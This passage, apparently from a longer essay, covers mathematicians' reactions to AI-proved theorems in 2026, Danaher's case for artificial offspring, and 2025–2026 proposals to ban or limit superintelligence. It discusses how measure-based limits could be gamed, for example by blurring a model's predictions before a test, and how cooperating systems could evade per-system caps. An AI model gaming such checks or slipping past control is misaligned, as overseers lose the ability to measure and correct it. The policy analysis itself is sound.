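A player who memorised a program's opening would score well on this measure, so it does not show how much the players worked out for themselves. Still, it counts against the idea that people stop developing once a machine is ahead of them. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine also exploited a weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest programs, winning 14 of 15 games with a trick it failed to recognise. He played without a computer's help, but another program had found the trick.

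Go fits Suits's theory because it was already a game before machines played it. Two people can play a new match every day, whatever AlphaGo has done. But once somebody has proved a theorem, a mathematician who hoped to be first can't regain that chance by competing only against humans.

### What mathematicians said in late 2026

After OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, Aaronson wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk that Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, gave two days after the announcement. He told some 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley, "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist." They interrupted him with angry questions throughout.

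Kevin Buzzard wrote *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) on the blog Xena just after Claude overtook his project on Fermat's Last Theorem. The post compares his colleagues' reactions to the stages of grief. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated work, and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze refuses to use AI. A committee of senior mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. One doctoral student was stuck on a minor step until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt. The student then wondered what the point of it all was, which suggests that they cared about more than getting the result.

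Buzzard wakes up excited every morning, and he thinks mathematicians have always valued understanding more than the number of theorems. Scholze gives an example. When two people found a curve that set a record for a property called rank, they also had a geometric explanation for it. AI has since found curves of higher rank, but it gave only their equations. "We didn't *learn* anything really," Scholze said. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that something people cannot understand should not count as a proof. The computer check leaves no serious doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so their argument is a poor reason to deny that it is settled. But they are right that people still lack the understanding they wanted from a proof.

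Several mathematicians would reorganize the profession around this missing part. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Terence Tao's view that mathematicians should put less weight on being first and more on "proof digestion", meaning explaining results, refereeing them and finding the right proofs for them. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want universities to judge candidates less by papers alone and more by talks, discussion and oral examinations. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the news to waking up and finding a familiar mountain gone from the view, but he also thinks producing mathematics may no longer be the bottleneck.

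AI may soon explain proofs better than people do, as it already helps Rubinstein write his guide to the Riemann proof, so a profession of explainers might not last either. Understanding is different, because nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf. A student who works through the Riemann proof for a year will have done something difficult and competent, whoever found the proof. This is the same achievement as learning Italian, and it is safe until machines can write knowledge straight into the brain. It is also more private than the achievements mathematicians are used to, since the world gains little from one more person who understands. (Mathematicians who publish their feelings about AI are not a random sample, so these reactions don't show how common each one is.)

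### Danaher's artificial offspring

Danaher, who fears that machines will deprive workers of achievements, also thinks that making the right machines could give human lives more meaning. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* starts from two thought experiments by Scheffler. In one, a person will live a full life but knows that a disaster will kill everyone else thirty days after her death. In the other, people can no longer have children, so humanity slowly dies out although no one dies early. Scheffler expects people to despair in both cases. Someone who spends her life looking for a cure for cancer, for example, wants future patients to benefit from it.

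Danaher calls the lives that continue after one's own death a *collective afterlife*, and he argues as follows:

1. A collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in people's present lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that make such sources of meaning more secure.
3. Artificial offspring would be more likely than biological children to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind.
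4. People therefore have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher's artificial offspring would be beings with human-like minds and values but sturdier bodies, like the android Data in *Star Trek*. They would not need air or water and could survive journeys between the stars. Creating them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy. Unlike Shiller, Danaher does not recommend replacing humanity. He argues that creating artificial offspring would benefit people alive now, who could still have biological children.

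Danaher argues that artificial successors would matter as much as human ones. He asks readers to imagine that, thirty days after they die, a disaster will destroy the next generation, which is entirely artificial. He expects them to despair as they would if that generation were human. But people can grieve for the loss of beings whose survival would not have consoled them for the end of humanity. A better test is whether people who learned that humanity was dying out would stop despairing if they heard that androids would carry on, and many probably would not.

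His treatment of consciousness is also too quick. He says people can infer that other humans are conscious only from their behaviour, so they should judge artificial offspring in the same way. But humans also share the same kind of brain and evolutionary history, and an AI has neither.

Danaher says in a footnote that the offspring must not be superintelligent, which is the most important limit on his argument. Their abilities should fall within the human range or slightly beyond it, since beings too different from people might stop caring about human projects. His argument therefore does not support building a collectively superior AI. It also suggests why such an AI might be a disappointing heir even if it cared about those projects. The cancer researcher can hope that her successors will build on her results, but a machine that could find the cure in an afternoon would not need those results.

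### Whether the greatest achievement can end achievement

An achievement can be great even if it makes further achievements of its kind impossible. The people who eradicated smallpox, a feat the World Health Organization declared complete in 1980, left no one else the chance to save a patient from it. This doesn't diminish their work, because the goal was to get rid of the disease. The makers of a safe machine that ended poverty and illness could defend their work in the same way.

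The comparison works less well for things people value doing. If a machine wrote every symphony worth hearing, composers would lose something that the audience's pleasure would not make up for. People would still have a good deal to achieve in games, private understanding and human relationships, so even the solved world would not end human achievement. But it would end most achievements that other people need, and an assessment of the machine's benefits should subtract that loss.

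The machine would also have to be humanity's achievement. If machines design their own successors, as Good expected, people contribute less to each new generation. Most people have contributed only by writing text that the models learned from, and hardly any of them meant to help build an AI.

Luck matters even more because, by Pachocki's account, developers understand little about what their training produces. If a superintelligence made the world as good as Bostrom hopes, its builders would have a strong claim to the greatest achievement in history, provided they had understood why it was safe. Without that understanding, they would have risked everyone's lives and been lucky that it turned out to be kind.

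## Proposals to forbid or limit superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

Most people whose lives would depend on that luck have had no say in whether anyone takes the risk. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners, a prime minister and the leaders of OpenAI proposed ways to forbid or limit superintelligence. They disagree about how far AI development should go and whether scientists, voters, governments or AI companies should decide.

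### A ban with two conditions

The best known of these proposals is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and says the ban should not be lifted before scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift the ban.

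Scientists and the public would each have a veto, which they could use for different reasons. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the public might refuse it because they did not want a machine to take over everything worth achieving. The Future of Life Institute's reasons for the ban range from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction, the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In its press release for the Statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute adds that AI tools could still help solve pressing problems.

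The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures soon afterwards, and the total later passed 71,000. The signers include religious leaders and five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. This range of signers suggests that the worry isn't confined to one political camp, but a self-selected list can't show that most scientists share it.

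Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk did not sign. The first three had signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the same year, Musk had signed the institute's call for a six-month pause.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The institute would answer that it wanted to publicize how many people oppose a rush, and a petition doesn't have to be a draft law. But Ball had found a real difficulty, because a developer can't be sure before training a model whether it will be a superintelligence. A law would have to base its limit on something people can measure before training.

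Ball also asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building one. Tests on weaker systems can supply some of the evidence, as engineers test a small model of a bridge. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that lessons from weaker systems may fail just when they matter, no number of such tests would produce a consensus. Scientists would also need a theory of how training shapes a machine's goals, which nobody has. Without one, a ban meant to last until there is a consensus would in practice be permanent.

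Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths. About sixty million people die each year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Suppose, very generously, that it would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay would then mean sixty million more deaths. But if the extra year of research lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about eighty million lives on average, counting only people alive now. So even on this assumption, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by that much, but not if people do nothing useful with the time.

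A ban in one country might also just move the work to another. For now, the most advanced systems need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so governments could probably check one another's compliance, though it is much less certain that they want to.

### What pollsters asked the public

*New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that in the institute's polling, 64 percent agreed with the Statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it released the Statement. The 64 percent includes both people who said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proved safe and controllable and people who said developers should never build it. The first answer is easy to choose, since waiting for proof of safety sounds sensible to almost anyone when the question includes no downside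 to waiting.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Because respondents had to weigh one against the other, this is better evidence of what people would give up, but the question was about AI in general rather than superintelligence.

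In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty percent favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans. Campaigners paid for both polls that asked about superhuman AI, and all three polls came before the striking results of 2026, which might have frightened people or won them over. Still, the answers are lopsided enough that most people in both countries probably did not want superintelligence soon, and "strong public buy-in" was a long way off.

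### Anthony Aguirre's line between tools and replacements

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who heads the Future of Life Institute, had already proposed a limit that developers could recognize before crossing it. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), he argues that the danger lies in combining three properties: high intelligence, generality, and autonomy, meaning the ability to act without supervision. Programs that predict protein shapes or play chess are highly intelligent but narrow. A system with all three properties could replace people instead of helping them, and people would struggle to control it.

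Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He would hold the makers of riskier systems strictly liable for harm and cap computing at about 10²⁷ operations to train a system and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it.

After the past two years' growth in computing power, a law capping training at 10²⁷ operations would probably forbid many of the largest companies' training runs as well as superintelligence. A million H100 chips could perform that many operations in under six days at full speed. A fixed cap also becomes looser as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, 10²⁷ operations would achieve as much after four years as 8 × 10²⁸ do today.

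The cap on running a system, 10²⁰ operations per second, equals 100,000 brains at Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, or one eighty-thousandth of humanity. The cap applies to each system separately, and the world's AI chips could already run about 900 systems of that size. If those systems worked together closely, it would be, as Good put it, "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or several. Aguirre's law would need to specify when cooperating systems count as one, or a collectively superior AI could emerge from systems that each obeyed the law.

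His distinction also faces commercial pressure. Companies already sell general models as agents that work for hours on their own, and customers pay for them because they need little supervision. The agents still need a good deal of help on longer tasks, so companies haven't clearly crossed his line. But a law that enforced it would have to stop them from fixing this weakness, which is the one their customers complain about most.

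### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable limit on superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limit could loosen as safety methods improved and people themselves became more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

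They suggest *perplexity* as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss that OpenAI's researchers have tracked for years.

Jakub Pachocki had proposed the measure eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict an enormous amount of text, so they should watch progress at prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, that range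 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely pieces of text. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits" that they won't cross until people reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. This proposal is much more specific than Altman and Brockman's. Constantin notes that their post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it and what would happen if a company broke it.

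In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the original, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses their principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right for now, but his criticism would be too harsh if the companies adopted something like Pachocki's milestone, because a developer that failed to reach it would have to stop.

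Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is a far better guide to a model's abilities than the computing used in training, which counts against caps on computing like Aguirre's. (Computing is easier for outsiders to check, because they can count chips and electricity.) But Kaplan sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

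The measure misses much of what makes models capable. When developers began using reinforcement learning at scale after pretraining, the models became much more capable while their loss hardly changed. A company can also game the measure by making its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by blurring the model's predictions just before the test and restoring them afterwards. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. OpenAI has reason to take this problem seriously, because Pachocki himself has warned that intensive training on difficult objectives can distort a model's good conduct.

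Scores from different companies aren't comparable either, because each company cuts text into pieces in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the page into 1,200 pieces and the other into 1,500, their losses per piece are 1 and 0.8, so the second looks better although it isn't. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, so a simple common limit would stop Anthropic sooner. Scoring every model per character of the same text would remove this particular problem.

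It is also difficult to use perplexity to set a limit "relative to people". In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research had people play the same guessing game and found them worse at it than even fairly small language models. AI therefore passed people on this scale years ago, when it was plainly less intelligent than they were. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but somebody would have to decide by other means how a model with a given score compares with people.

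### Burnham's permanent rule

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made his own proposal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes his core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
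- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham's rule does not limit how capable AI may become. It permits a superintelligence that people can control, but if Musk is right that nobody can control something far more intelligent than people, it forbids superintelligence forever. The rule therefore depends on the answer to the scientific question in the Statement's first condition, but it does not require scientists to agree before developers go ahead.

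He also says that elected governments should shape AI's future, and hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. That may be too late, since Mowshowitz's naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, may also not sign. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump thinks the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

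### Never, not yet, or only so far

| Proposal | What it would permit | Who would decide | What it measures AI against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | tools that lack intelligence, generality or autonomy | lawmakers | an amount of computing |
| Statement on Superintelligence | anything less than superintelligence until both conditions hold | scientists and the public | "all humans" |
| Altman and Brockman | AI up to a limit that moves with the safeguards | companies at first, with society to decide how far | "people", by way of text prediction |
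| Burnham | any AI that people can control | elected governments | no human standard |

Aguirre comes closest to saying that superintelligence should never be built, the Statement would forbid it for now, and OpenAI would allow development only up to a point. None of the three clearly compares AI with humanity working together. The Statement's introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which could mean each person individually or everyone combined. The first reading is more natural and makes more sense for a ban. A machine that beat the best person at everything could still be far weaker than eight billion people, so under the second reading developers could build it and run as many copies as they liked. Karnofsky's argument implies that even the first reading may set the threshold too high, since enough systems no better than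 people could be dangerous.

OpenAI's measure doesn't account for how many copies of a model are running. A model has the same perplexity whether a company runs one copy or a hundred million, although the hundred million could do vastly more. Burnham's rule has a similar gap, because people might keep control of each system and still lose control of an economy that no longer needed them. A limit meant to prevent a collectively superior AI would have to cover how many systems run and how closely they work together, as well as how capable each one is.

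### Who benefits from inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who works on digital culture at University College Cork, argues in the *Noema* essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* that talk of an inevitable superintelligence serves those who build AI systems. If people accept that it is certain to arrive, they can only ask who should build it, and the companies can present themselves as the experts everyone needs. Meanwhile, the harm that AI already does, through surveillance or bad working conditions, gets less attention.

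This is a fair criticism of Sutton's argument for succession, and to some extent of OpenAI's proposal. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and they want to measure the danger with a score that OpenAI itself calculates. The criticism applies less to the Statement, because people who thought superintelligence was inevitable would not campaign to prohibit it. O'Sullivan could reply that even a ban helps the companies by treating their boldest promises as credible. But a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and after the proofs of 2026 it is hard to dismiss the prospect of superintelligence as salesmanship.

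His question about who gains is most useful for judging the remedies. Sutton fears centralised control of AI, and a ban would give governments new powers over research. Leaving the limits to the companies also concentrates power among a few unelected executives. The independent checks Burnham demands would reduce that danger while barely limiting anyone's freedom, and OpenAI could accept them now by letting outsiders calculate its perplexity scores.
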